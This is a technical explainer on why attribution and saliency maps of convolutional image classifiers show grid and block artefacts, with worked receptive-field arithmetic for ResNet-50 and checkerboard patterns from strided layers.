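# Blocky artefacts in attribution maps of convolutional networks: telling learned structure from architectural bias

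## What an attribution map shows and three sources of a block pattern

An attribution map (also called a relevance map or saliency map) gives each position of an input a score for its contribution to one output of a neural network. For image classifiers, people usually lay the scores over the photograph as a heat map. Maps of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, often contain squares, checkerboards or patches slightly to one side of the object. These shapes are hard to interpret because their spacing tends to match numbers in the network's design.

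A network might label a photograph of a dog on a lawn "pomeranian" and have a heat map with highlighted squares, each 32 pixels wide, over the head and some of the grass, even though nothing in the photograph is square. The network may have based its answer on square regions, so that a pixel just inside an edge counted and its neighbour just outside did not. But many common architectures also impose a 32-pixel spacing, so the same squares could appear if the network had responded only to the smooth outline of the dog's face.

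### Convolution, stride and the backward pass

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters (or kernels), which are small arrays of weights, often 3×3. Each filter slides across the input, and at each location the layer multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). The sums form a two-dimensional array called the filter's feature map. The weights stay the same at every location, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge lies. Training sets the weights, while the designer chooses the filter's size and how it moves.

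The stride is the number of positions the filter moves between one output and the next. A stride of 2 has the same effect as sliding by single steps and discarding every other output along each axis, which leaves a quarter of them. Designers often add padding, a border of zeros that lets the filter reach over the edge of the input. For an input of width $i$, a filter of width $k$, a stride $s$ and a border of $p$ zeros on each side, the output has width

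$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

A filter 3 wide, with stride 2 and one pixel of padding on each side, gives 3 outputs for an input 5 wide. It also gives 3 for an input 6 wide, because there is no room for another full step. The filter's centre then visits columns 1, 3 and 5 of the 6, and their average position is half a pixel left of the middle.

A pooling layer slides a window in the same way but has no weights, and it outputs the average or the maximum of what the window covers. Most networks also apply a rectifier (ReLU) after each convolution, which replaces negative values with zero. Strides multiply from layer to layer. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) examined ResNets, a widely used family of networks with shortcut connections around groups of layers. In those ResNets, an image 224 pixels wide shrinks to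 a final feature map of 7×7. Dividing 224 by 7 gives 32 pixels, the width of the squares over the dog. The last layers turn these feature maps into one score per class.

Most attribution methods also need a backward pass, which starts from one output and applies the chain rule layer by layer down to the pixels. The result is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. Convolution is linear, so one can write it as a matrix $C$. For a 4×4 input and a 3×3 filter with stride 1 and no padding, $C$ turns 16 numbers into 4, and the backward pass multiplies by the transpose $C^T$, which turns 4 numbers into 16 along the same connections. When the stride is larger than 1, multiplying by $C^T$ is equivalent to putting zeros between the incoming values and filtering the result, as *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference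 in CNN Classifiers* (2026) describes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the rules for the other layers. A rectifier passes the gradient only where its input was positive, and max pooling sends it only to the position that held the maximum.

### Six ways to compute a map

Write $S$ for the class score, $x$ for the image and $x_i$ for one pixel value. The plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues takes a single backward pass:

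$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} \right|,$$

with the largest of the three values where a pixel has three colour channels. A high score marks a pixel that needs only a small change to move the class score a lot.

Gradient times input multiplies the signed gradient by the pixel value, $x_i \, \partial S / \partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains it as a first-order approximation of the effect on the output of setting the pixel to zero. A black pixel with value 0 therefore scores 0, however sensitive the network is to it.

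Both methods fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, yet at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero. Their integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often black, to the actual image:

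$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the example, this gives 1, which is the whole change. In general, the scores of all pixels sum to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output but hands down shares of the score in place of derivatives. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a unit $i$ with activation $a_i$ receives from each unit $k$ above it a part of the relevance $R_k$ in proportion to what it fed into $k$ through the weight $w_{ik}$:

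$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} R_k.$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) requires the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this requirement rather than by a single algorithm, so different rules that satisfy it can give different maps of the same prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that LRP reduces to gradient times input when the activations are piecewise linear and the bias terms are included in the denominators.

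Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient over each feature map $A^k$ (with $Z$ positions) to get one weight per map, and then add up the weighted maps and keep the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big).$$

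Grad-CAM generalises the older class activation map (CAM), which works only for networks that average their last feature maps and feed the averages directly into the class scores. A Grad-CAM map is the same size as the feature map, 14×14 for the VGG and AlexNet networks in the Grad-CAM paper, so software must enlarge it to cover the photograph.

Occlusion needs no gradient at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of the image with a grey square and watched the classifier's output. If $x^{(p)}$ is the image with the square at place $p$, one can write the score as

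$$O_p = S(x) - S(x^{(p)}).$$

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how the square moves across the image with a fixed step width. The results form the heat map. In one example, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. When the square hid the face but left a ball in view, the top label became "tennis ball".

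Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and occlusion highlighted very similar regions for a cat in one test image. This is decent evidence about which regions matter for the cat, but very weak evidence about the edges of any block, because both methods are coarse. Agreement between attribution methods is generally poor. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a heat map can be interpreted only with the choices behind it (the baseline, the propagation rule, the kind of perturbation).

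### Where a block pattern can come from

The squares over the dog have three possible origins. One is a *method artefact*, a pattern that the attribution or display procedure adds and that does not describe the network's response. For example, a "network" for 4×4 images might return only the brightness of the top-left pixel. If we slide a black 2×2 square over a bright image in steps of two and assign each drop in the output to all four pixels under the square, the map shows a 2×2 block of equal scores, even though three of those pixels do not affect the output.

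Implementation invariance, an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, identifies some of these cases. It requires identical attributions for any two networks that give identical outputs for every possible input. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy the axiom, but LRP does not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that scores from methods that violate it may carry information about the architecture. A pattern that differs between two networks with identical outputs cannot describe their response, which is the same for both.

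*Architectural sensitivity* means that the network actually responds unequally to equal changes at different pixels, in a pattern fixed by its architecture. The simplest example is a 1×1 filter with stride 2. It reads one position in every 2×2 block and skips the other three, so brightening a skipped pixel doesn't change the output, whatever the weights or image. A dotted grid in the map of such a layer is therefore correct. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 contain such layers. In complete ResNets, Kim and colleagues found a milder form that they call pixel sensitivity imbalance, in which pixels that contribute strongly lie next to pixels that contribute only a little.

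In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus saw aliasing (false patterns from sampling too sparsely) in the second-layer features of the network that had won the ImageNet contest the year before. They attributed it to the stride of 4 in the first layer, and reduced the stride to 2 and the filter width from 11 to 7. The aliasing disappeared and classification improved, but because they made both changes at once, the improvement may not be due to the stride alone.

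*Learned dependence* means that training has made the network's output depend on image content at some location. If every horse photograph in the training set has a square watermark in the bottom left corner, the network may well learn to rely on the watermark. A square of high attribution in that corner then correctly shows what the network uses.

In a documented case involving a regular grid, *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) examined a ResNet-50 trained to tell photographs from AI-generated images. The photographs in its dataset were JPEG files, and the generated images were uncompressed. Compressing a generated image made the detector much more likely to call it natural. Compression might have this effect by removing traces of generation, so the study also compressed real portrait photographs, which have no such traces. The more compressed these were, the better the detector recognised them as natural.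 The problem persists in a test set that *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) measured. The real images shared one JPEG quantisation table (the list of rounding steps in the file header) and the synthetic images shared another, so a program could separate the two classes using only the file headers.

JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8×8 pixels, so a map of a detector that has learned to use traces of compression could show an 8-pixel grid that comes from the files. Many networks also have a layer whose units lie 8 pixels apart, which could produce the same grid. Regular spacing is a reason to suspect the architecture, but it does not prove that the architecture caused the pattern.

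### Why the sources mix

The architecture determines where a grid can appear, and the trained weights determine how strong it is. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a 2×2 filter and stride 2. The windows do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of the four weights. With weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, the gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels of every block and −1 at the fourth. Changing the −1 to 1 makes the gradient uniform and removes the grid, even though the stride is the same. Training is unlikely to find such a balance by itself. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) notes that optimisation can hardly ever satisfy the balancing condition exactly for transposed convolution, the operation that carries gradients back through a strided layer and that some networks also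 use to enlarge feature maps.

So the network in the opening case may have learned to respond to the dog's face but, because of its strides, respond more strongly to some pixels of the face than to their neighbours. A gradient map would show this as a fine ripple over the face. If the software enlarges a Grad-CAM map by copying values, the map of the same prediction would show large squares there. The warm region is learned, the ripple comes from the architecture, and the edges of the squares come from the method. Because these have different causes, a grid is not evidence that the network ignored the face, nor does a plausible highlight on the face show that the grid was learned.

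The literature has not settled on what to call the ripple. Herdt and colleagues treat it as noise and work to remove it, yet they also suggest that the original network may really rely on fewer pixels because its strided layers give some pixels more influence than others. A checkerboard in an exact gradient is architectural sensitivity under the definitions above, at least for very small changes to the image. Whether it matters for changes of realistic size has to be tested. *ConwayNet* (2026), a study of networks designed so that neighbouring units suppress one another, reports that one network's saliency maps reflected the sensitivity built into its design and not what the network relied on.

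Sundararajan and colleagues faced a related difficulty. No empirical test they could think of separated errors in the model from errors in the attribution method, or either of them from side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms. Axioms exclude some method artefacts, but they cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. Both shape the network's function, and a method that depends only on that function will show whatever is in it.

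### Maps as evidence

Blocky artefacts do little harm when a map is only an illustration, but they can mislead someone who draws conclusions from it. A radiologist might use a map to check that a diagnosis rests on the lesion, and Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, judge the grid artefacts in one type of chest X-ray map bad enough to rule out clinical use. Climate researchers hope that a highlighted area far from the Pacific could reveal an unknown link between El Niño and that region. Square patches like those that Landt-Hayen, Rath and colleagues (2023), in *Fact or Artifact?*, found in relevance maps of a convolutional network make such a discovery harder to trust.

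The same doubt applies to patterns that are not grids. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) looks for markers of autism in attribution maps of brain scans, and the strongest signal runs along the outer rim of the cortex. The study warns that this signal may partly reflect preprocessing, such as removing the skull from the scan, rather than anatomy.

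Coarse maps are also used in further calculations, where the blocks are no longer visible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for shortcuts, which are cues that happen to correlate with the label in the training data. It computes Grad-CAM at the last convolutional block, enlarges the map to image size and, in one variant, summarises it in blocks 8 or 16 pixels wide. In a network whose final units lie 32 pixels apart, sixteen of the 8-pixel blocks fit into the area of a single unit, so a statistic that treated them as separate measurements would count much the same value sixteen times.

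## Working out the grid and the offset that an architecture imposes

The size, stride and padding of the network's filters determine the correct position of the squares over the dog and how much of the photograph each one represents. The squares' 32-pixel spacing doesn't give either, but anyone can calculate both before computing a map and without knowing the trained weights.

### The recursions

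The receptive field of a unit (one position in a feature map) is the set of input pixels that can affect it at all. Rows and columns follow the same rules, so one axis is enough. Number the pixels from 0 and the layers from 1. Layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, with $p_l$ positions of padding on the left. Three quantities build up from layer to layer: the total stride $S_l$, which is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units, the width $r_l$ of the receptive field, and the pixel position $c_l$ of the centre of the first unit's field. At the image itself $S_0 = 1$, $r_0 = 1$ and $c_0 = 0$. After that,

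$$S_l = s_l \, S_{l-1}, \qquad r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, S_{l-1}, \qquad c_l = c_{l-1} + \left(\frac{k_l - 1}{2} - p_l\right) S_{l-1}.$$

Unit $u$, also counted from 0, has its centre at $c_l + u S_l$.

The formula for $r_l$ gives the width of the receptive field. A filter 3 wide reads one unit and its two neighbours, so if adjacent units lie 8 pixels apart, the field widens by 16 pixels. The shift in the centre, $c_l$, depends on the difference between $(k_l - 1)/2$ and the padding. When the two are equal, the middle of the filter starts on the first unit of the layer below, and the centre doesn't move.

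Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the same sums by working from the output back to the image. Pooling windows count as filters, and rectifiers have width 1 and do not affect the sums. A dilated filter has gaps between its weights, so its width $k$ is replaced by its full span, $\alpha(k-1)+1$, where $\alpha$ is the dilation factor.

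The formulas don't include padding on the right, although it can add one more unit at the end of a row. According to the manual for *MatConvNet* (2014), a MATLAB library, the Caffe library rounds up when it counts pooling positions, where the usual formula rounds down. A window 3 wide with stride 2 and no padding, moving over 112 positions, then gives 56 outputs in Caffe and 55 under the usual formula. The manual numbers pixels from 1, so its offsets are one higher than those used here.

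### ResNet-50 on a 224-pixel image

ResNet-50 begins with a 7×7 convolution and a 3×3 max pooling. Four groups of blocks follow, and each block has one 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions. The 1×1 filters don't widen the receptive field, so the calculation needs only the layers below.

| Layers | Filters that widen the field | Total stride | Receptive field | Map width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
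| First convolution | one 7×7, stride 2, padding 3 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Max pooling | one 3×3, stride 2, padding 1 | 4 | 11 | 56 |
| Group 1 | three 3×3 | 4 | 35 | 56 |
| Group 2 | four 3×3, the first with stride 2 | 8 | 91 | 28 |
| Group 3 | six 3×3, the first with stride 2 | 16 | 267 | 14 |
| Group 4 | three 3×3, the first with stride 2 | 32 | 427 | 7 |

In group 4, for example, the first filter works on units 16 pixels apart and adds 32 pixels to the receptive field. The other two work on units 32 pixels apart and add 64 each, which takes the field from 267 to 427. Kim and colleagues also report 427 for this version of the network, the one in PyTorch's torchvision library. Araujo and colleagues list 483 for a TensorFlow version. The same calculation gives 483 if each of the last three strides moves one block earlier, to the end of the preceding group, so the name "ResNet-50" alone does not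 determine the size of the field.

Shortcut connections give a signal several routes from the image to the same unit. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) points out that a layer with such connections has a whole set of receptive field sizes, and that the figure usually given is the largest. In ResNet-50, along the route that takes every shortcut after the pooling layer, the final units read windows only 11 pixels wide with centres 32 pixels apart, which leaves 21 unread pixels between one window and the next. All the routes in ResNet-50 share their centres, but this isn't true of every network. Araujo and colleagues describe a toy network in which two routes with different padding have different centres, and one output depends on 6 input values while its neighbour depends on 5.

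A visible 32-pixel square is therefore one cell of the final map, and its width is only the spacing between cells. The receptive field behind the cell is 427 pixels wide, more than the whole image, and the fields of two neighbouring units share 395 of those 427 columns. Apart from the units in the first row and first column, every unit in the 7×7 map can respond to every pixel of the photograph, so a hot square on the grass could come from evidence that lies entirely on the dog.

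### Where the software draws the cells

Every filter in this ResNet-50 that is wider than 1 has an odd width and symmetric padding of $(k-1)/2$, so the offset $c$ stays at 0 through every layer. The final units are centred at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192. *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014) uses the same padding rule to match windows in an image to positions in a feature map, and notes that any other padding requires an offset.

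Software that enlarges a map knows nothing about these centres. It usually divides the image width $W$ into $n$ equal cells, one per unit, and draws the middle of cell $u$ at

$$d_u = \left(u + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{W}{n} - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For 7 cells across 224 pixels, the values are placed at 15.5, 47.5 and so on up to 207.5. Each value then appears 15.5 pixels to the right of and below its unit's true centre, which is almost half a cell in each direction. A patch that belongs on a dog's nose is shifted towards its chest or off its face.

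This happens because the seven true centres lie too far to the upper left, averaging pixel 96 when the middle of the image is at 111.5. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, trace this to the strided layers. With a 224-pixel input, a ResNet's filters use the padding at the left and top of every strided layer but stop before reaching the padding at the right and bottom, because another full stride would not fit.

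The figure of 15.5 pixels is deduced from the formulas rather than measured. The closest documented case is a shift inside a network, reported in *Drop an Octave* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2019). They built networks that keep some feature maps at half resolution, then enlarge them and add them to the others. They found that enlarging a map after a strided convolution with an odd filter, such as 3×3, moves the whole map to the lower right. The formulas above give a shift of half a position for one such layer and 15.5 pixels for five layers of stride 2. Their remedy was 2×2 average pooling, whose windows are centred where the enlarged cells go. A ResNet-50 of this kind reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet with average pooling and 76.3% with strided convolution. Alignment may not explain the whole gain, since 2×2 max pooling, which uses the same windows, reached only 77.0%.

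*FaPN* (2021) assumes similar misalignment in networks that label every pixel, and adds a layer that learns an offset for each position. Such a layer could correct a fixed shift, but using it doesn't show how large the shift was.

Other networks and drawing rules give different shifts. Araujo and colleagues list the field size $r$ and the accumulated left padding $P$ for common networks, which put the first centre at $(r-1)/2 - P$. The table below applies this formula to 224-pixel images unless it gives another size.

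| Network and drawing rule | True centres | Drawn centres | Shift of the drawn map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (torchvision), equal cells | 0 to 192 | 15.5 to 207.5 | 15.5 right and down |
| ResNet-50 (torchvision), corners aligned | 0 to 192 | 0 to 223 | from 0 to 31, right and down |
| ResNet-50 (torchvision), 225-pixel image, corners aligned | 0 to 224 | 0 to 224 | none |
| ResNet-50 (TensorFlow), equal cells | 2 to 194 | 15.5 to 207.5 | 13.5 right and down |
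| VGG-16, equal cells | 15.5 to 207.5 | 15.5 to 207.5 | none |
| MobileNet (TensorFlow), equal cells | 31 to 223 | 15.5 to 207.5 | 15.5 left and up |

VGG-16 needs no correction because it shrinks its maps with unpadded 2×2 pooling. The centre of an even window lies between two units, so each pooling layer moves $c$ by half the current spacing: 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, which add up to 15.5.

In the TensorFlow MobileNet, the error has the opposite sign. Its first centre is at pixel 31, which matches the formulas if all five strided 3×3 layers are padded only on the right and bottom, since each missing position on the left moves the centre by 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels, depending on the layer. With symmetric padding, the first centre would be at pixel 0. Two implementations of the same architecture can therefore give maps with errors in opposite directions, and averaging them would hide the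 error.

Most enlargement functions offer corner alignment as an option, which PyTorch calls `align_corners`. A forum post, *What we should use align_corners = False*, illustrates both settings. With the option on, the function treats values as points and places the outermost ones on the corner pixels of the image. With it off, the function treats values as small areas and lines up the borders of the map with those of the image. For a 7×7 map on 224 pixels, corner alignment stretches the spacing from 32 to about 37.2 pixels. The shift then grows from 0 at the left edge to 15.5 in the middle and 31 at the right, so no single correction fits the whole map.

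The advice is the opposite for a 225-pixel image. Alsallakh and colleagues show that ResNets use their padding evenly at this size and produce an 8×8 final map, with cell centres at 0, 32 and so on up to 224. Corner alignment therefore places every cell correctly, while the equal-cell rule shifts cells towards the middle by up to 13.6 pixels.

In a network without padding, the size and spacing of the drawn squares can be unrelated to the total stride. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) favours unpadded networks because each unit then corresponds to an exact patch of the image. Its example has a 200-pixel field and a total stride of 8, which gives a 4×4 map on a 224-pixel image. The true centres run from 99.5 to 123.5, near the middle of the image. Ordinary enlargement would draw four 56-pixel squares across the full width, with the centres of the outer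 squares 72 pixels from their true positions.

The safest course is to ignore the enlargement function's defaults and place each cell at its computed centre. *One-class Damage Detector Using Deeper Fully-Convolutional Data Descriptions for Civil Application* (2023) does something close to this for photographs of damaged structures, spreading each value as a blurred spot around the centre of its field. Even then, the offset is easy to lose. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) also replaces each cell with a blurred spot, but its printed formula centres spot $i$ of a 14-cell VGG-16 map at pixel $16i$, whereas the recursions put it at $16i + 7.5$.

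### How much of the field counts

The geometric centre is only a guide to where a trained unit is most sensitive, because training can make the filters asymmetric. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the 3×3 filters of each layer in ResNets trained on 224-pixel images and found strong asymmetry in some layers next to the strided ones. Retraining at 225 pixels greatly reduced the asymmetry and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%, so uneven padding had skewed the learned weights. Zero padding can also produce lines parallel to the image borders. The same team found such lines in the feature maps of a traffic-light detector even when the input was entirely zero.

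The pixels of a receptive field also differ greatly in influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines the effective receptive field as the region of pixels with a non-negligible impact on a unit, and measures the impact of a pixel $x_{i,j}$ on the central unit $y_{0,0}$ by the gradient $\partial y_{0,0} / \partial x_{i,j}$. To compute this gradient, one sets the gradient to 1 at the central unit and 0 at all others, then runs the backward pass. Because the result depends on the image, one averages over many images.

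Counting routes explains the shape. Take a stack of layers along one axis, with filters 2 wide, stride 1 and every weight equal to 1. One layer below the central unit, the gradient is 1, 1. Two layers down it is 1, 2, 1, and four layers down it is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Each number counts the routes from that position up to the unit. The outermost pixels have one route each and the middle ones have many, and as the stack deepens the numbers approach a bell curve (a Gaussian). For $n$ layers with equal weights and filters of width $k$, its standard deviation is

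$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n (k^2 - 1)}{12}}.$$

Twenty layers of 3×3 filters have a theoretical receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the bell-shaped distribution of influence within it has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of only 3.7 pixels. With eighty layers, the field is 161 pixels wide and $\sigma$ is 7.3 pixels. Because the field grows almost fourfold while $\sigma$ only doubles, the influential part takes up a smaller share of the field as networks deepen.

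The proof assumes that all layers share the same non-negative weights. For random weights with mean zero, Luo and colleagues applied the same argument to the variance of the gradient. In their simulations, the size of the effective receptive field grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. The theorem constrains only the overall bell shape, so the influence of individual pixels can depart from the curve and form a fine checkerboard, which Kim and colleagues later observed in ResNets.

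The effective receptive field widened in both networks that Luo and colleagues tracked during training. One, a ResNet that labels the pixels of street scenes, has a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels wide. Training increased the diameter of its effective field from about 100 pixels to about 150, still under a third of the theoretical width.

Measurements on larger trained networks do not follow the square-root rule. Kim and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the final units of torchvision ResNets, using photographs of birds. For ResNet-50, $\sigma$ was 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically, and the Gaussian explained 94.5% of the variation. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have far larger theoretical fields, of 971 and 1451 pixels, but their $\sigma$ was also about 60, so the measured field had stopped growing with depth. This may be because the rule comes from plain stacks of convolutions, while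 these networks have shortcuts that let much of the signal bypass the added layers. The image edge may also contribute, because a Gaussian with $\sigma = 65$ spans 260 pixels within two standard deviations of its centre, and the image is only 224 pixels wide.

Further training does not always widen the field, either. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, $\sigma$ fell to about 57 by 59 pixels, though the test images had also changed. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025), which uses convolutional networks to simulate materials, argues that training fits the effective field to the correlations in the data. If so, training could either widen or narrow the field.

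*Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) adds a correction to the theory. Its gradient measure matches the variance Luo and colleagues analysed only when the average gradient is negligible. Training generally makes this average non-zero, and this average then contributes to the measured field, so a derivation for random weights may not apply to a trained network.

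The effective field is not always round, either. Luo and colleagues found a rectangular one with dilated filters, and one of the networks compared in *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023) has a field with a horizontal and vertical bias. Its growth in ResNet-50 is regular, though. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured the field on 5,000 photographs and found that it grows from one group to the next by roughly the ratio of the strides, so it about doubles each time the feature map's resolution halves.

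For a class activation map, these measurements matter more than the theoretical field. If the fitted Gaussian for ResNet-50 is accurate, only about 4% of a final unit's sensitivity falls inside the 32-pixel square that represents it on the map. The proportion is about the same for VGG-16, where Kim, Koo and colleagues measured a $\sigma$ of 32 to 33 pixels at a layer whose cells are 16 pixels wide. These measurements are averages over many photographs, and for any one image the sensitivity may be concentrated elsewhere in the field.

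Published sizes for the effective receptive field are hard to compare because definitions differ. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* reports one standard deviation, while the materials study counts every pixel above 1% of the maximum. On a perfect Gaussian, the 1% rule gives a radius three times as large. Some papers use the term for the theoretical field. For example, *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) defines the effective receptive field as every pixel that can influence a unit.

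### What to write down before looking at a map

The grid and its offset should be predicted before anyone examines the heat map, because someone looking for a grid can easily find one in almost any map. The values in brackets are for the torchvision ResNet-50 on a 224-pixel image.

- The total stride after each strided layer (2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels). These are the candidate periods for a fine pattern.
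- The spacing of the drawn cells, which depends on the map width and the enlargement rule (32 pixels for equal cells, about 37.2 with aligned corners).
- The centre of the first unit (pixel 0), which fixes the phase of the grid, meaning each pixel's position within one period.
- The shift between drawn and true centres at both edges of the image (15.5 pixels throughout, or 0 to 31 with aligned corners).
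- The standard deviation of the effective field, measured on the trained network itself where possible (about 65 pixels).
- Periods from outside the network, such as the 8-pixel blocks of a JPEG file or the step of an occluding square.
- The factor by which the display enlarges the image. At four times the size, the squares are 128 pixels wide and the shift is 62.

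## How strided layers and pooling put a grid into gradients

Fine patterns in a gradient map can repeat at intervals equal to the network's total strides, but whether they do depends on how the backward pass distributes the gradient among the pixels under each filter. With a stride of 1, the filter applies every weight once to each pixel away from the border. With a larger stride, it applies only some of its weights to each pixel, and the pixel's position within the stride (its phase) determines which ones.

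### One strided filter

Take a single row of pixels $x_j$ and a filter with weights $w_0, \dots, w_{k-1}$, stride $s$ and no padding. Output $u$ is

$$y_u = \sum_{m=0}^{k-1} w_m \, x_{su+m}.$$

Let $g_u = \partial S / \partial y_u$ be the gradient that arrives at output $u$ from the layers above. Pixel $j$ feeds output $u$ through the weight $w_{j-su}$, if the filter has a weight with that number, so the chain rule gives

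$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j} = \sum_u w_{j-su} \, g_u.$$

This operation is a transposed convolution. For each output $u$, it places a copy of the filter, scaled by $g_u$, over the pixels that output was computed from. Neighbouring copies start $s$ pixels apart, and their values add up where they overlap. Many papers use the older name "deconvolution", which Dumoulin and Visin advise against because the operation does not undo a convolution.

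From one output to the next, the index $j - su$ changes by $s$. With a stride of 2, even-numbered pixels therefore meet only $w_0, w_2, w_4, \dots$ and odd-numbered pixels only $w_1, w_3, \dots$. If every $g_u$ equals 1, the gradient at a pixel away from the border is simply the sum of the weights for its phase $r$:

$$R_r = w_r + w_{r+s} + w_{r+2s} + \dots$$

For the filter (1, 1, 1) with stride 2, $R_0 = 2$ and $R_1 = 1$. A row of nine pixels has four windows, over pixels 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–8. The gradient along the row is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, because pixels 2, 4 and 6 lie in two windows and the others in one. The interior pattern 2, 1, 2, 1 appears even though the weights are equal, and it is the same for every image.

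In two dimensions, a 3×3 filter of ones with stride 2 gives the four pixels of each 2×2 block gradients of 4, 2, 2 and 1. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) points out that the patterns along the two axes multiply, so a ratio of 2 along a row becomes a ratio of 4 in the image. The paper is mainly about networks that generate images, but it notes that the same patterns can appear in gradients.

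They also give evidence that a gradient grid can be strong enough to have visible effects. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns only from gradients passed back through the discriminator. The generated images had strong artefacts with a period of 2 pixels when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, and very mild artefacts when the stride was 1. The generator in this test had no built-in tendency towards or against checkerboards, so the discriminator's stride is the likely cause, although the evidence is sample images rather than measurements.

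*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the same problem in images optimised to activate a chosen unit, which fill up with fine, meaningless patterns. It reports that each strided convolution or pooling layer adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient's magnitude, which it describes as an important but partial explanation. A fine pattern in a gradient map may therefore also have other causes.

### Several layers

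A second layer with the filter (1, 1, 1) and stride 2, placed on top of the first, passes down the values 2, 1, 2, 1. In the lower layer, each even-numbered pixel receives two neighbouring values, which add up to 3, and the odd-numbered pixels each receive a single value, alternately 2 and 1. The result is 3, 2, 3, 1, with a period of 4. The two layers can be merged into one filter with stride 4 and weights 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, whose phase sums are also 3, 2, 3 and 1.

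A third layer gives 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4, 1, with a period of 8. The ratio between the strongest and weakest pixels has grown from 2 to 3 to 5, and after five layers it is 13 along a row and 169 in two dimensions. Most of the unevenness still has the finest period, 2 pixels. In the two-layer pattern, even-numbered pixels average 3 and odd-numbered pixels 1.5, while the differences within each set are smaller. A plain gradient map may therefore show mainly a 2-pixel period, even when the full pattern repeats every 32 pixels.

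Real networks also have stride-1 layers between the strided ones, and these change the grid as the gradient passes back through them. A stride-1 filter (1, 1, 1) turns 2, 1, 2, 1 into 4, 5, 4, 5, which is much more even and has its larger values at the other positions. A stride-1 filter (1, 1) removes the pattern completely. Odena and colleagues state that such layers can remove artefacts whose period divides the filter width and weaken others whose period is shorter than the filter. This is reliable only for filters that average. The edge detector (−1, 2, −1) turns 2, 1, 2, 1 into 2, −2, 2, −2, leaving only the grid pattern.

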